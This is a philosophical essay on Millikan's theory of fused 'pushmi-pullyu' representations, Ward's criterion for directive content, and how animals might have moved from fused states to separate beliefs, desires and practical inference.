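Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter standard. The challenge comes from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation and not just a cause. A heartbeat reliably causes oxygen to be distributed, but it would be odd to say that the heart orders the blood to distribute it. A motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle, makes the muscle contract, but Ward denies that its firing represents the command "contract". Ward calls such states *triggers*.

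For Ward, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to bringing about some outcome, and could do so through different behaviours. For example, a state in the premotor cortex, a region that prepares movements, makes a monkey grasp an object. The monkey uses different fingers and movements depending on the object and the position of its hand, but the outcome is always a grasp. We can explain this by supposing that the state represents the outcome. The state counts as directive even if it never varies the behaviour in practice, as long as it would if, say, the monkey lost a finger. The contribution must be specific because otherwise too many states would count as representing an outcome. Some states of the cerebellum, for instance, keep the body balanced, which people need to throw a ball, but those states don't represent throwing a ball.

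By this standard, Anna's desire to play the cello is a directive representation, since she could pursue it in many ways. Hunger is too, at least in an animal that can get food in different ways. Anna's memory of the key isn't, because it doesn't contribute to any one outcome. Under Ward's criterion, having effects is not enough for directive content, which gives us another reason to reject Artiga's fourth premise.

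Papineau's suggestion that states lose directive content when they are no longer tied to a specific behaviour seems to conflict with Ward's view, as does a tradition going back to David Lewis. In this tradition, a signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a report if the receiver has to deliberate. Ward replies that philosophers in this tradition assume that the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. The two views are also compatible if the "response" is an outcome that the receiver can reach in different ways. A directive state would then be tied to an outcome but not to a behaviour, and a belief would be tied to neither.

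Shea objects to a proposal similar to Ward's, by the philosopher Carolyn Price, because it would not count many motor commands as directive, although they play an important part in explaining behaviour. The same objection applies to Ward's criterion. On Shea's account, the brain state that drives a response to the left is directive, but on Ward's it is just a trigger if it can produce only one movement. Ward accepts that the view is revisionary and that neuroscientists should attribute directive content much less often than they do.

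Ward doesn't discuss the hen's call but does discuss the bee dance, which passes. A dance can bring a bee to a certain place however the wind makes it fly, so the dance is tied to the place and not to a particular way of flying. The hen's call seems to pass for the same reason. If the hen calls from the gate, chicks on opposite sides of the gate run in opposite directions to reach it.

But someone could object that both chicks are doing the same thing, running towards the sound. Ward raises this problem about other cases. If we divide behaviours finely enough, even a heart has several ways to circulate blood, since it can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute. Ward suggests counting behaviours as different only when the explanation we want requires it, or only when the consumer treats them as different, but sees difficulties with both. On the second suggestion, the case for counting the chicks'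 behaviours as different is fairly good, because turning left and turning right need different commands to the legs. A better test would be to put a fence between the chick and the hen. If the chick finds its way round, the call is tied to getting to the food. If it just pushes against the fence, the call may be tied only to running towards the sound, and it begins to look like a trigger.

If the call fails Ward's criterion, it could still have descriptive content, because the criterion applies only to directive states. The call could represent that there is food by the gate, and cause the chick to run there without directing it to. This would be a problem for Millikan in two ways. First, the simplest representations would only describe, as on Artiga's Simple Account, and directive representations would be a later addition, not one of two kinds that separated from a single original state.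 Second, a purely descriptive state would be useful to an animal that can't make inferences, as long as the state triggers the right behaviour. Millikan would have to restrict her claim to descriptive states that don't have a fixed use, like Anna's memory of the key. That weaker claim is still plausible, and it explains why an animal needs inference before it can benefit from stored facts of that kind.

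The hen's call may well meet Ward's standard, but some of Millikan's simplest examples almost certainly don't. The nerve signal that triggers a blink closes the eye in only one way, so by that standard it is no more a command than a motoneuron's firing. Anyone who accepts the standard can still hold that fused states such as the bee dance came before beliefs and desires, but not that the simplest representations are fused.

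## The argument from practical inference

Millikan gives her reason for thinking that separate beliefs and desires demand more of an animal than simple fused states in two sentences of the 1995 paper. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A purely descriptive representation is of no ultimate use to an animal unless it combines with a representation of a goal.
2. A purely directive representation is of no use to an animal unless it can combine with a representation of a fact.
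3. To combine a goal with a fact in order to settle what to do is to make a mediate practical inference.
4. So an animal can't use purely descriptive or purely directive representations unless it can already make mediate practical inferences.

Millikan moves from the first of those two sentences to the second without stating the premise that combining is inferring, although she says much the same thing near the start of the paper. After those sentences, she adds that storing facts one has no immediate use for, or having goals one doesn't yet know how to act on, is "surely more advanced" than using simple fused states.

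### An inference and its middle term

The word "mediate" comes from traditional logic. An immediate inference has one premise, as when someone concludes from "No fish are mammals" that no mammals are fish. A mediate inference has two premises and needs something to connect them. When Anna goes to the kitchen for coffee, her inference is:

- Goal: to have coffee.
- Fact: the coffee is in the kitchen.
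- Action: go to the kitchen.

The middle term, coffee, occurs in both premises but not in the conclusion. If Anna wanted coffee but knew only that her neighbour's key was under the flowerpot, nothing would follow from her goal and that fact.

Anna still has to move her legs, and the right direction depends on where she is. She therefore needs another premise from perception, such as that the kitchen is through the door on her left, and she joins it to the rest through a second middle term, the kitchen. Millikan discusses this step in *Some Different Ways to Think* with the example of bees. She thinks bees have maps that record where landmarks are relative to one another, because a bee carried to any spot in its territory can fly straight home once it has its bearings. The map alone doesn't show the bee which way to fly from where it is, so the bee has to identify a place on the map with a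 place it sees. Millikan calls this a mediate inference, with the place as its middle term.

An animal that makes practical inferences needs some way to recognise when two representations are about the same thing. Millikan borrows the example of Oedipus from Jerry Fodor. Oedipus wants not to marry his mother and knows that he is marrying Jocasta, but he doesn't conclude that he should stop, because he has no idea that they are the same woman.

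Many philosophers would set a higher standard for practical inference. According to Aguilera's *¿Qué animales son racionales?*, Donald Davidson, John McDowell and Robert Brandom hold that it requires thoughts structured like sentences, which we can attribute only to creatures with language. On that view, Millikan's argument would imply that only humans can use separate beliefs and desires. But she needs only the kind of inference she attributes to bees, so her argument leaves open which animals have separate beliefs and desires.

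### Precondition, benefit and cause

It is easy to read more into this argument than Millikan puts there. When someone says that separate states depend on inference, they could mean any of these claims:

- *Precondition*: an animal can't use separate states unless it can make practical inferences.
- *Benefit*: what an animal gains from having separate states, it gains by using them in inferences.
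- *Cause*: separate states evolved because they let animals make useful inferences.

Something can be a precondition without being a benefit or a cause. People must be able to grip a pen to write with it, but gripping isn't the benefit of writing, and the ability to grip doesn't explain why people began to write. A benefit may also have nothing to do with why something exists. Noses are good for holding up spectacles, but they didn't evolve for that. In Millikan's terms, the causal claim is that making inference possible is a proper function of separation. To support that claim, she would need evidence about what separation did for the animals in which it first appeared.

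The 1995 paper clearly supports the precondition claim, since Millikan writes that the capacity for inference "must already be in place". It also supports a weak form of the benefit claim, because if separate states are useless until they combine, any use they have comes from combining. But this doesn't show that separate states are better than fused ones. Millikan claims that advantage only in the later essay, where she writes that putting facts and goals back together can bring "a huge gain in flexibility of action".

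The 1995 paper doesn't support the causal claim. Its only evolutionary explanation is Millikan's remark that organisms often develop more specialised structures, and inference plays no part in that. In the later essay, Millikan suggests that the first percepts with several uses may have been just a side effect of economical sense organs. If so, the causal claim is false for at least the first step.

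Some of Millikan's other remarks also count against the causal claim. In *What's Inside a Thinking Animal* (2014), she speculates that humans differ from other animals more in how they form concepts than in how they make inferences, and says the differences in practical reasoning don't especially impress her. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought* (2025), she suggests that humans may have been the first to have thoughts that simply state facts, and that all animal knowledge may be knowledge of how to do things. If both suggestions are right, animals reasoned practically for a very long time without representing facts separately, so the benefits of inference weren't enough to bring about separation. These are speculations, and the 2025 suggestion is hard to reconcile with what she wrote earlier about bees' maps. But they fit the precondition claim, which implies only that inference came no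 later than the use of separate states.

### Whether facts need goals

Facts are useful for inferring other facts as well as for deciding what to do. Millikan's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can lead her to conclude that Susan has returned it, and that inference involves no goal. Perhaps, then, animals first benefited from stored facts in this way. Millikan allows for this when she writes that facts have no *ultimate* utility without goals. Inferring one fact from another can't help an animal survive if it never affects what the animal does.

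However, facts can affect what an animal does without combining with a goal. Suppose a monkey sees fresh claw marks on a tree and concludes, from its knowledge of what makes such marks, that a leopard is nearby. Suppose also that this conclusion is a fused state, the same one that the sight of a leopard would produce, and that it sends the monkey running for cover. The monkey's knowledge about claw marks has helped to protect it, even though no goal was among the premises.

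Millikan could reply that the inference is practical because it ends in a state that directs action. But then the first premise needs rewording, because a fact would be useful if it combined with other facts to produce a fused state. And if practical inferences have a goal among their premises, she would be wrong to say that the animal needs "at least" the ability to make them. The monkey's case still requires a mediate inference, though, so this objection changes only the kind of inference the argument needs.

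Another objection is that most of what people know never serves any purpose. Millikan calls facts with no known practical use "dead facts" and thinks that humans began to collect them on the principle that something kept in the attic for seven years will eventually come in handy. The first premise can allow for dead facts if it concerns the ability to store facts rather than each fact. A few useful facts can explain why the ability persists, just as a few useful blinks can explain why blinking does.

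Springle objects in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'* that so-called dead facts are useful in inquiry, where people try to explain things and justify what they say. This doesn't threaten the premise, because if Anna wants to know why the sky is blue, a fact about how air scatters light serves that goal. But almost any fact could serve someone's curiosity, so if curiosity counts as a goal, the premise rules out very little.

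### Combining without inferring

A goal might be useful before it combines with any facts, although this seems even less plausible at first. Millikan points out that the simplest way for an animal to reach a place where it can act, such as one with food, is to wander until it happens on one. A state that only set an animal wandering at feeding time could therefore be useful even if the animal had no idea where to find food. The animal would still have to detect the food when it got there, so the goal would eventually have to combine with a perceived fact, but this combination could be very simple.

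A newborn rat pup sucks at any nipple that touches its face, but a few days later it does so only if it is hungry. Its hunger and the touch together determine what it does, but this needn't involve a middle term. Hunger may let the signal from the touch reach the muscles. Similarly, two switches in series must both be on for a lamp to light, but no inference takes place.

The pup isn't quite a counterexample to the premise that combining is inferring, because its hunger also describes the body as short of food and so isn't purely directive. But Millikan suggests that drives that come on in a cycle, with nothing to trigger them, may be purely directive. If such a drive worked like the pup's hunger, it would be a purely directive state useful to an animal that couldn't make inferences, and the premise would be false of some very simple states.

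It may be hard to tell this kind of switch apart from inference. Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, says that it is difficult to distinguish internal reasoning from certain other processes of computation in the mind. But the middle term gives us at least a rough test. If someone tells Anna that the coffee is now in the garage, she goes there without needing practice, because coffee still connects her goal with the new fact. Suppose, however, that all a pup's hunger did was open the path from that particular touch to sucking. If the pup learned that milk now came from somewhere else, it couldn't use this fact without a new connection, because a switch works only for the states it already connects.

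Millikan's argument is stronger for the states she mainly has in mind, such as Anna's memory of the key and her desire to play the cello. Neither evolution nor earlier learning can have set up a connection between the memory and every use Anna might find for it. For states like these, the premise that combining is inferring is plausible, and so is the conclusion that an animal needs inference to use them. Millikan hasn't shown that the same holds for every state that only describes or only directs.

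Even for these states, the argument requires only a limited capacity for inference. Millikan contrasts the chick's direct response to the hen's call with an "all-purpose cognitive mechanism", but an animal could represent facts separately from goals without such a general mechanism. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons for acting are bound to a specific context. Suppose that a monkey can combine what it knows about its companions' ranks with various social goals, but can't reason in this way about food. It can then use separate representations of facts and goals in its social life, even though its beliefs about rank are much less widely useful than Anna's beliefs about coffee.

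### The problem of which came first

The word "already" in Millikan's conclusion raises a problem. A practical inference takes a goal and a fact as its premises. But before the separation, animals had only fused states. If they already had to be able to make practical inferences, it is unclear what premises they used. Natural selection doesn't favour an ability that no animal has occasion to use. But it wouldn't have favoured separate states first either, if they were useless without inference.

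One answer is to drop "already". The premises show that separate states are useless without inference, which leaves open that the two developed together gradually. The premises also concern only the use of separate states, so animals might have had purely descriptive states as a by-product of something else before they could infer anything from them. In the later essay, Millikan says she believes facts came before inference.

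But we could also keep "already" if animals first made inferences with fused states, which Bauer's account of such states allows. Millikan's remarks about bees provide an example, though she doesn't use them for this purpose. She holds that the nectar mark on a bee's map is fused as long as the bee uses it only to fly to the nectar, and that the bee must join its map to what it sees. It follows that the bee makes a mediate inference with a fused premise. The mark gives the bee both a place and the goal of going there, the bee perceives where it is, and so it flies in the right direction. This is compatible with Bauer's test because the bee uses the whole mark and doesn't detach the fact from the goal.

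This solves the problem, because the bee's ability is useful before there are any separate states. If a later animal began to use marks on its map for several purposes, it would already have a way of joining them to other representations. But the solution makes it harder for Millikan to say that using fused states is "a much simpler affair" than using separate ones. Finding nectar with a map doesn't look much simpler than finding coffee in the kitchen. Her comparison holds for simple fused states such as the hen's call, which are the ones she mentions when she states the argument.

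### Practical reasoning as a search

Millikan's *Styles of Rationality* (2006) gives another account of practical reasoning and suggests a different answer. In the traditional model, which goes back to Aristotle, an agent has a goal, recognises that some action is a good way to achieve it, and therefore takes that action. This is like a proof, in which the premises justify the conclusion. Springle quotes Millikan's view that actual practical reasoning is "not like a proof but like a search for a proof". We begin with something we would like to do and try, largely by trial and error, to construct something like a proof that ends in an action.

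Suppose Anna goes to water her neighbour's plants and finds the door locked. She thinks of ringing the bell, but the neighbour is away. She thinks of climbing through a window, but the windows are shut. Then she remembers the key under the flowerpot. If she wrote out her reasoning afterwards, she would write only that she wants to get in, the key opens the door, and the key is under the flowerpot, so she should lift the flowerpot. This leaves out most of what she did, which was to think of possibilities and reject those that wouldn't work. Harman makes a related point when he says that formal logic is not a theory of the reasoning process. He also says there is evidence that we reason by satisfying many constraints in parallel. If so, we may not try possibilities one at a time, but we still have to find one that works.

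Millikan connects this account with Dennett's idea of a "Popperian creature", which tries actions out in its head before it tries them in the world. The name comes from Karl Popper, who said that humans can let their hypotheses die in their stead. According to Aguilera, Millikan holds that to be a rational animal is to be a Popperian creature. She thinks that some non-human animals may try actions out in this way using fused percepts, which show them things to climb, places to hide and so on, and where these lie in relation to themselves. A cat on a high wall, for example, might consider jumping to the shed roof and jumping to a branch before doing either. Humans can also reason about facts far beyond what they perceive, and Millikan argued that this requires the ability to recognise contradictions between their thoughts.

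In 2006 Millikan thought that reasoning of this human kind depended on language. Twenty years later, in *Reply to Alison Springle*, she says that she would have to think again about whether other animals are rational, and that she is no longer sure of any argument that language had to come before, or together with, thoughts that state facts. The 1995 argument doesn't depend on this question, because its premises mention inference but not language.

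If the 2006 account is right, practical reasoning helped animals choose among opportunities they perceived before they had separate representations of facts and goals. Considering a jump is safer than making it. But it isn't clear that this is the ability that separate representations require. The cat has to predict where each jump would take it and prefer one of the results. It doesn't need a middle term to connect the branch with its own position, because it already perceives how far away the branch is. Anna has to find, among the thousands of things she knows, a fact relevant to her goal. An animal could be good at the cat's task but unable to do Anna's.

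Thinking of reasoning as a search also shows that separate states require more than the numbered argument suggests. An animal that could draw the right conclusion from a goal and a relevant fact, but had no way of bringing the two together, would have little use for its stored facts. The chick doesn't have this problem, because the hen calls when there is food and the chick can act at once. But Anna can't tell from the key under the flowerpot when she will need to remember it. So the third premise should say that an animal has to find a relevant fact as well as infer something from it.

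Aguilera objects that practical reasoning is not always trial and error. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, she describes a kind of instrumental reasoning in which a creature can't achieve its goal directly, so it thinks of another state of affairs that would help and that it knows doesn't yet exist. On Camp's view, the creature must see the connection by spontaneous insight, without learning it through trial and error or conditioning. This may not be a deep disagreement with Millikan, because Camp seems to mean trial and error in the world, and an animal that tried things out in its head could look to an observer as if it had an insight.

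But Aguilera is right that instrumental reasoning involves something that the cat's reasoning doesn't. Anna wants the key only because it would open the door, and she can't see it yet, so her goal isn't part of a percept in the way that the cat's possible jumps are. Aguilera thinks that animals without language might have such goals, because the goals need not be structured like sentences. Even so, an animal that reasons in this way already has goals that are at least partly separate from what it perceives. So if practical reasoning came before separate beliefs and desires, it must at first have been more like the cat's reasoning or the bee's use of its map.

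## Steps from fused to separate states

In the 1995 paper, Millikan argues that animals need practical inference before they can use separate facts and goals, but she hardly discusses how separate states could have developed from fused ones. She addresses this in *Some Different Ways to Think*, which describes a series of creatures, starting with a frog that snaps at flies and ending with people who collect facts for their own sake. The text in circulation dates from 2008, but Millikan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists the essay as a talk she gave in Bremen in September 1997, two years after the paper. The date matters because the two works seem to conflict on whether facts or inference came first.

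Millikan describes the essay as a survey of the ways in which it seems possible a priori for a creature to govern its behaviour by inner representations, that is, before anyone has checked which real animals do so. The series isn't an evolutionary history, and it wouldn't matter much to her if real frogs turned out to be cleverer than the one she describes. The series can show that a path of small, useful steps leads from fused states to beliefs and desires, but not that any animal's ancestors took that path.

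### Reflexes, affordances and drives

A signal in the frog's optic nerve varies with when a fly passes and at what angle, and it makes the frog snap at that time and angle. The signal is fused because it does both. It concerns the fly, not the pattern of light on the frog's retina, because the frog gets fed only if there is a fly. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, a comment on a psychological theory about perception and action, holds that even the most primitive representations are mostly about things at a distance. The frog in the essay can't hold back its response even when it is full, and it has nothing to infer because one signal determines what it does.

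A newborn rat pup works in the same way, but a few days later it sucks only when it is hungry. Its hunger is a fused state, but of a kind the frog lacks, because it can't get the pup fed on its own. When a healthy frog's signal is correct, its tongue goes to the fly, but a healthy pup can be correctly hungry and still get nothing until it meets a nipple. Millikan finds the same gap in small animals that take cover when a small shadow glides over the ground, since they also have to perceive somewhere to hide. An animal at this step can therefore have a goal that it doesn't yet know how to reach. The pup still makes no inference, since its hunger works like a switch.

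In the next step, the pup isn't hungry. Millikan supposes that the touch signal still occurs but doesn't reach the nerves that control sucking, so the pup perceives the nipple and does nothing. She suggests that this is what Gibson meant by perceiving an affordance. Gibson's wording puzzles her, because a possibility can't act on the senses. On her account, only the nipple acts on the pup, and the resulting state would make the pup suck if it were hungry. States like this let an animal keep track of its opportunities without acting on them. If it notices the holes and bushes around it while it feeds, it can run to one as soon as a shadow appears.

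Millikan holds that in these states the animal perceives something as there to be used in a certain way, rather than perceiving a fact, although the states look descriptive. A hole, a bush and the underside of a log may have nothing in common except that the animal can hide there, and its perception groups them only for that purpose. In the 1995 paper Millikan classed perceived affordances as directive, while in the essay she treats them as only potentially directive. The difference is small, since in both works the animal's possible action determines what the state represents.

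In an older animal, hunger controls more than one reflex, making the animal readier to act on the sight or smell of food or on a path that might lead to it. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, traditionally called such a state a drive. Most drives respond to something, as hunger responds to a lack of food, but on the standard view some arise as the animal matures, or in cycles, without an outside trigger. Konrad Lorenz suggested that animals also become readier to do what they haven't done for a while, and the psychologist C. R. Gallistel explained the seemingly purposeless play of higher animals in a similar way. Millikan suggests that states like these could be purely directive. They would let an animal act without waiting for a stimulus, and they wouldn't require inference. But they are much simpler than desires, because they vary only in when they occur. Anna's desire to play the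 cello differs from a desire to play the violin in what would satisfy it, and these signals have no structure that could mark such a difference.

By Millikan's definition, though, few of these states would be *purely* directive. On her theory, a state can describe a condition that didn't cause it. Pietroski's creature, for example, responds to dawn light, but its response represents the absence of predators. Similarly, suppose an inner clock makes an owl ready to hunt every evening, which has helped owls because mice come out after dark. The owl's readiness then describes the evening as dark, even though darkness doesn't trigger it. And if animals play because unused skills decay, the urge to play describes some skill as needing practice. Perhaps only a drive that came on at random would be purely directive.

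### Chains of affordances

A fly passing in front of a frog puts the frog in what Millikan calls a "B-condition", where B stands for "blissful". In a B-condition, an animal can get what it needs by responding to one thing it perceives. Animals that don't move about wait for such conditions to come to them. The frog does a little better by sitting where there are flies. Millikan suggests that the whole development of perception and cognition consists of better and better ways of searching for B-conditions.

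Her simplest example of such a search is a baby that turns its head towards a touch on the cheek. Turning doesn't feed the baby, but it makes the baby more likely to feel a nipple on its mouth, which it can then suck. The search is worthwhile if the probabilities of its steps, multiplied together, exceed the probability that the opportunity would have arisen anyway. If turning brings the mouth to a nipple six times in ten, and the baby then manages to feed half the time, the chain succeeds three times in ten. Ignoring the effort of turning, this is worthwhile if the baby would otherwise get fed less often than that.

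An animal might have many such branching chains, and cues along the way might make it readier to take the branches more likely to succeed. Gallistel calls this structure a *lattice hierarchy*. Such an animal could reach its goals from many different starting points, and its behaviour would look very flexible. Still, Millikan thinks it would be natural to say that it didn't think. Each response puts the animal where it perceives the next opportunity, so it needs no representation of the whole chain and makes no inferences. She adds that learning by reward and punishment, as psychologists traditionally conceive it, changes which links the animal has but not the kind of structure they form.

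However long the chains become, the animal perceives no facts. Millikan imagines a snake that chases a mouse when it sees it, strikes when it feels the mouse's warmth, and swallows when it smells it. The snake perceives first something to chase, then something to strike, then something to swallow, and it doesn't register that these were all the same mouse. Millikan says the story that some real snakes are like this is largely apocryphal, but that such a snake is possible. If so, a creature can do everything it needs to with an object without representing the object.

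### Percepts with several uses

Millikan's account of how facts enter starts from efficiency. An animal that eats both mice and frogs, or eats mice and flees from snakes, would waste resources on a separate pair of eyes for each. Good vision is also hard to build, because the animal has to recognise a mouse at different distances and angles and in different light, while ignoring shadows and leaves moving in the wind. An animal with a visual system that can do this should use it for as many purposes as possible.

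The same percept then serves several motives. A fish that sees another of its own kind may court it, fight it or follow it. The percept describes the same thing in each case, but it directs behavior less definitely, because the response now depends on which drive is active. The fish can use a single sense in all parts of its life, and this still takes no inference. The active drive lets the percept trigger one of the responses, much as hunger lets touch trigger sucking in the rat pup.

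The other half of Millikan's account concerns surplus information. A visual system that can recognise mice, frogs, snakes and members of its own species has to rely on quite general principles, so it will also register other small objects that the animal has no use for. If the animal then acquires a way to experiment with this information, or to search it for associations, it can find uses that natural selection didn't provide. Suppose a bird's eyes register the colour of stones, but nothing in the bird has ever used it. If most white stones in the bird's territory have grubs under them, it can learn to turn over white stones when it is hungry. Millikan says such an animal perceives facts for "completely indeterminate uses", and concludes that it has purely descriptive states.

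This is the most important step in the series, and it raises a problem for her theory of content. If the consumer determines what a state represents, and nothing in the bird uses the colour of stones, then the bird's visual states carry information about colour without representing it. Millikan can reply that the learning mechanism is a consumer. Its function is to find uses for what the eyes register, and it can succeed only if the states it works on correspond to real features of the bird's surroundings, such as colour. This seems right. But once the bird has learned to turn over white stones, seeing one makes it do so if it is hungry, so the percept is again a perceived affordance. If anything here is purely descriptive, it is the percept as the learning mechanism uses it, before the bird has learned what to do with it.

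### Joining a map to perception

Percepts of this kind place things only in relation to the animal itself. Millikan compares a frog's percept of a pebble with the sentence "There is a round pebble in front of Kermit". The sentence has a word for Kermit, and we can replace that word to describe what is in front of someone else. The frog's percept has no part that stands for the frog, and no change to it would make it about what is in front of another animal. At the next step, animals represent how things in the world are related to one another without including their own position.

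Millikan introduces this step with the problem of getting home. Suppose an animal remembers only the paths it has taken, as a network of places with links between them. When it wants to go home, the places closest to home along these links become the most active, and it takes the path with the strongest signal. This may get it home, but only by paths it knows, which may be very roundabout. The network doesn't record the angles at which the paths turn and cross, so the animal can't tell when the two ends of a long path are a few metres apart. A map records these angles and has room for places the animal has never visited. Millikan therefore thinks an animal that makes maps has to start with some innate grasp of geometry, like a blank sheet on which it can enter landmarks.

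Her example is the bee. Biologists dispute whether bees have such maps, but the reasoning applies to any animal that does. Suppose a bee's map places the hive 300 metres east and 400 metres north of a pond. This is true wherever the bee is, so the map is useful for many journeys. For the same reason, the map can't guide any journey alone. A bee west of the hive and a bee east of it could have the same map, but they would need to fly in opposite directions to get home.

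Now suppose that the bee sees the pond 100 metres to its north. It can add the two distances and directions together:

- From the bee to the pond (perception): 0 metres east, 100 metres north.
- From the pond to the hive (map): 300 metres east, 400 metres north.
- From the bee to the hive: 300 metres east, 500 metres north.

So the bee should fly about 580 metres in a direction somewhat east of north. The pond is the middle term because it occurs in the first two lines and drops out of the third, as coffee drops out when Anna concludes that she should go to the kitchen. The addition gives the right result only if the pond on the map is the pond that the bee sees. If the bee has mistaken a different pond for this one, it will fly to the wrong place.

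Marking the bee's own position on the map wouldn't help, because the bee could keep the mark in the right place only by recognising places on the map in what it sees. Marking the goal wouldn't help either. Millikan holds that "no isolated icon of the objective world can guide action", even one that clearly marks the place the animal wants to reach. ("Icon" is her word in the essay for these simpler representations.) The bee needs a goal, a map and a percept, and only the percept connects the other two with the bee's wings. She calls combining the three a *practical* inference because it yields an action, which varies with the bee's relation to the hive.

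The bee's adding of distances can count as inference for Millikan, even though an autopilot can also add distances. She doesn't require inference to be conscious or to involve sentences, and the bee meets the rough test that separates inference from a switch. If it learns of a new patch of flowers and enters it on the map, it can fly there from anywhere it recognises, without new practice. A rat has to work out where on its map it is even if the map and its reader are a single mechanism, so Godfrey-Smith's doubt about whether rats have a map-reader doesn't affect this point. Ryder and colleagues report that he relies partly on Reid and Staddon's computational model of the rat's mapping system.

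Millikan also expects an animal with a map to explore, gathering facts for practical reasons but with no particular practical goal in view. She compares this to industry's support for theoretical research, which must have possible applications in view. The bee's map, for example, probably shows only places of interest and useful landmarks. So the facts an animal collects at this step don't depend on any one goal, but what the animal can do still limits which facts it collects.

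Maps of space are only the simplest case. An animal that can reconstruct an object's whole shape from the sides it has seen can plan to use a side it can't see now. An animal that has tasted one lemon can expect the next to be sour, because what it learns about one lemon holds for others. Both abilities require the animal to recognise the same thing under different appearances, as the bee has to recognise the pond. Millikan doesn't think that the animal must build all this into one model of the world. It could store fragments, like overlapping street maps of parts of a city, and join two of them when it needs to.

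### Trying out possible outcomes

Some animals, including humans, also represent what leads to what. In the simplest case, an animal thinks one step ahead to what will happen if it takes an opportunity it perceives, and the expected result attracts or repels it. In the harder case, the animal wants something it could bring about only through several changes in the world. Millikan's example is an animal that wants shelter in a certain sort of house.

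The bee's method won't work here because it relies on the fixed geometry of space. Once the bee knows where it and the hive are, it can work out the straight line between them. Possible outcomes have no such geometry, since each one opens up several more. An animal that could do any of ten things at each of three steps would face a thousand possible sequences, with no general formula for picking out those that end in a house. Millikan therefore thinks that the animal has to imagine alternative chains one by one until it finds one that leads from its present situation to its goal, which is what makes it a Popperian creature.

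Trying out chains of outcomes requires a more elaborate goal than any earlier step. A drive only determines when to act, whereas this animal has to represent the kind of house it wants so that it can tell which imagined outcomes would satisfy the goal. It also has to recognise its present situation as one from which a certain chain starts, and the end of one link as the beginning of the next. These are all middle terms, so the process involves inference in Millikan's sense. Looking one move ahead need not involve inference if the animal simply reacts to an outcome it expects.

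In the 1995 paper, Millikan mentions the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that we imagine an action without performing it by blocking the normal connections to the muscles. Jeannerod cites evidence that imagining a movement and making it use some of the same parts of the brain. If he is right, the ability to imagine an action may depend on something much older. When a rat pup feels a nipple but isn't hungry, a state that would normally produce a movement occurs without producing it. The Popperian creature does something similar deliberately when it imagines an action.

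### A common code

Human beings, at the end of the series, keep track of dated events in distant places and use facts to infer other facts that have no known bearing on anything they want to do. Millikan thinks that this requires a different kind of representation from the one perception uses. Someone catching a ball needs a percept that is rich in detail, that changes as the ball moves and that the brain can produce quickly. A stored fact is for use in inferences, and nobody can specify in advance which ones. Ideally, Anna could combine her memory of the spare key, for example, with any other fact that shares a middle term with it. Millikan thinks that the facts should therefore be in a uniform system of representation, or common code.

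Two representations can be about the same thing and still be hard to combine in an inference, because they may have different structures. "XII" and "12" stand for the same number, but the method of multiplying that children learn at school works only on "12". Millikan's example is an inference with a mental Venn diagram, made of overlapping circles, as one premise and a mental sentence as the other. She thinks that no general rule of inference could apply to these premises, even if together they implied a conclusion. She suggests that information from the different senses may need translating into something like a common medium before people can reason with it flexibly, and that this may be the fundamental difference between perception and cognition.

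Her own bee shows that inference doesn't always need a common code. The bee's map leaves out the bee and its percept places everything in relation to the bee, so the two have different structures, and yet the bee joins them. It can do so because natural selection has supplied a way of joining these two kinds of state in particular. What a common code adds is that an animal can join facts for which it has no such special arrangement. How far the facts that an animal collects can interact is therefore a matter of degree, and Millikan regards it as an important question to ask about any species that collects facts. (She also discusses how animals could come to represent that something is not the case, which she thinks takes a further and very sophisticated step.)

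### Whether facts or inference came first

In 1995 Millikan concluded that an animal can't use either kind of pure state unless it can already make mediate inferences. In the essay she writes, "Facts enter before inference and before articulate goal icons, I believe". By articulate goal icons she means goals with some structure, unlike the bare signals that drives provide. She adds that facts could enter without disturbing the lattice hierarchy at all, and nothing in that hierarchy makes inferences. Taken at face value, this contradicts the 1995 paper.

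The later essay also contains the earlier claim, so a change of mind in the two years between the papers wouldn't explain the conflict. When Millikan introduces human beliefs and desires in the essay, she writes that facts and goals, once separate, have to come together again for use, and that "practical inference is needed" for this. She cites the 1995 paper for the notion of a fused state and gives no sign of withdrawing anything in it.

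More likely, she means something narrower by "fact" when she says that facts came first. The facts that enter before inference are about how things around the animal stand in relation to it now. Her 1995 examples are of stored information, such as the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which she can hold anywhere and for years. In the essay she brings in inference only with maps, which leave out the animal's position. This helps, but it can't be the whole answer, because the 1995 premise covers every representation that only describes, including descriptions of what is in front of the animal. Such a state would be as useless as an unread map if nothing connected it with what the animal wants.

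In the essay, the animal's motives provide the connection. A fish that sees another fish courts it or fights it depending on which drive is active, without needing a middle term. Here a goal and a fact together settle what the animal does without inference, so one premise of the 1995 argument is too strong. This can work because the percept represents a fact only in the weaker sense. It places the other fish to the animal's left or right, which gives the animal a direction to move in whatever its motive. By contrast, the fact that the hive is north-east of the pond gives a bee no direction to fly in, however much it wants to go home.

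So the two texts agree if we restrict the claim about inference to facts that leave out the animal's own position, or for which the animal has no ready-made response. Anna's memory of the key fits both descriptions. The restricted claim is still interesting because it covers almost everything we ordinarily call a belief. But Millikan can no longer say that purely descriptive states appear only once an animal can make inferences. If the essay is right, an animal with a few drives and a good general-purpose eye already has states that describe without directing, and these require little more of it than fused states do.

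### The account in *Varieties of Meaning*

Millikan returned to these questions in the last part of *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). Trakakis writes in a review of the book that she asks there how and why organisms acquired inner representations more sophisticated than fused ones. Two chapters are titled "Detaching Representations of Objects" and "Detaching Goal State Representations", so she now explains the separation of facts and of goals in different ways.

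Her account of objects relies on evidence about the brain, which the essay lacked. Vertebrates have two visual systems, and Millikan uses them to show how the descriptive part of a fused state could separate from the directive part. The ventral system detects what objects the animal confronts, and the dorsal system directs its movements. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes on the book, describes this as a division between identifying an opportunity for action and identifying how the animal stands in relation to it. This is good evidence that real animals separate some descriptions from the control of movement, but not that they have purely directive states. To guide a hand to a cup, the dorsal system has to register where the cup is, so its states are fused by Millikan's definition. The two systems suggest that a descriptive state split off and left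 a fused state behind, which is roughly what the essay leads us to expect.

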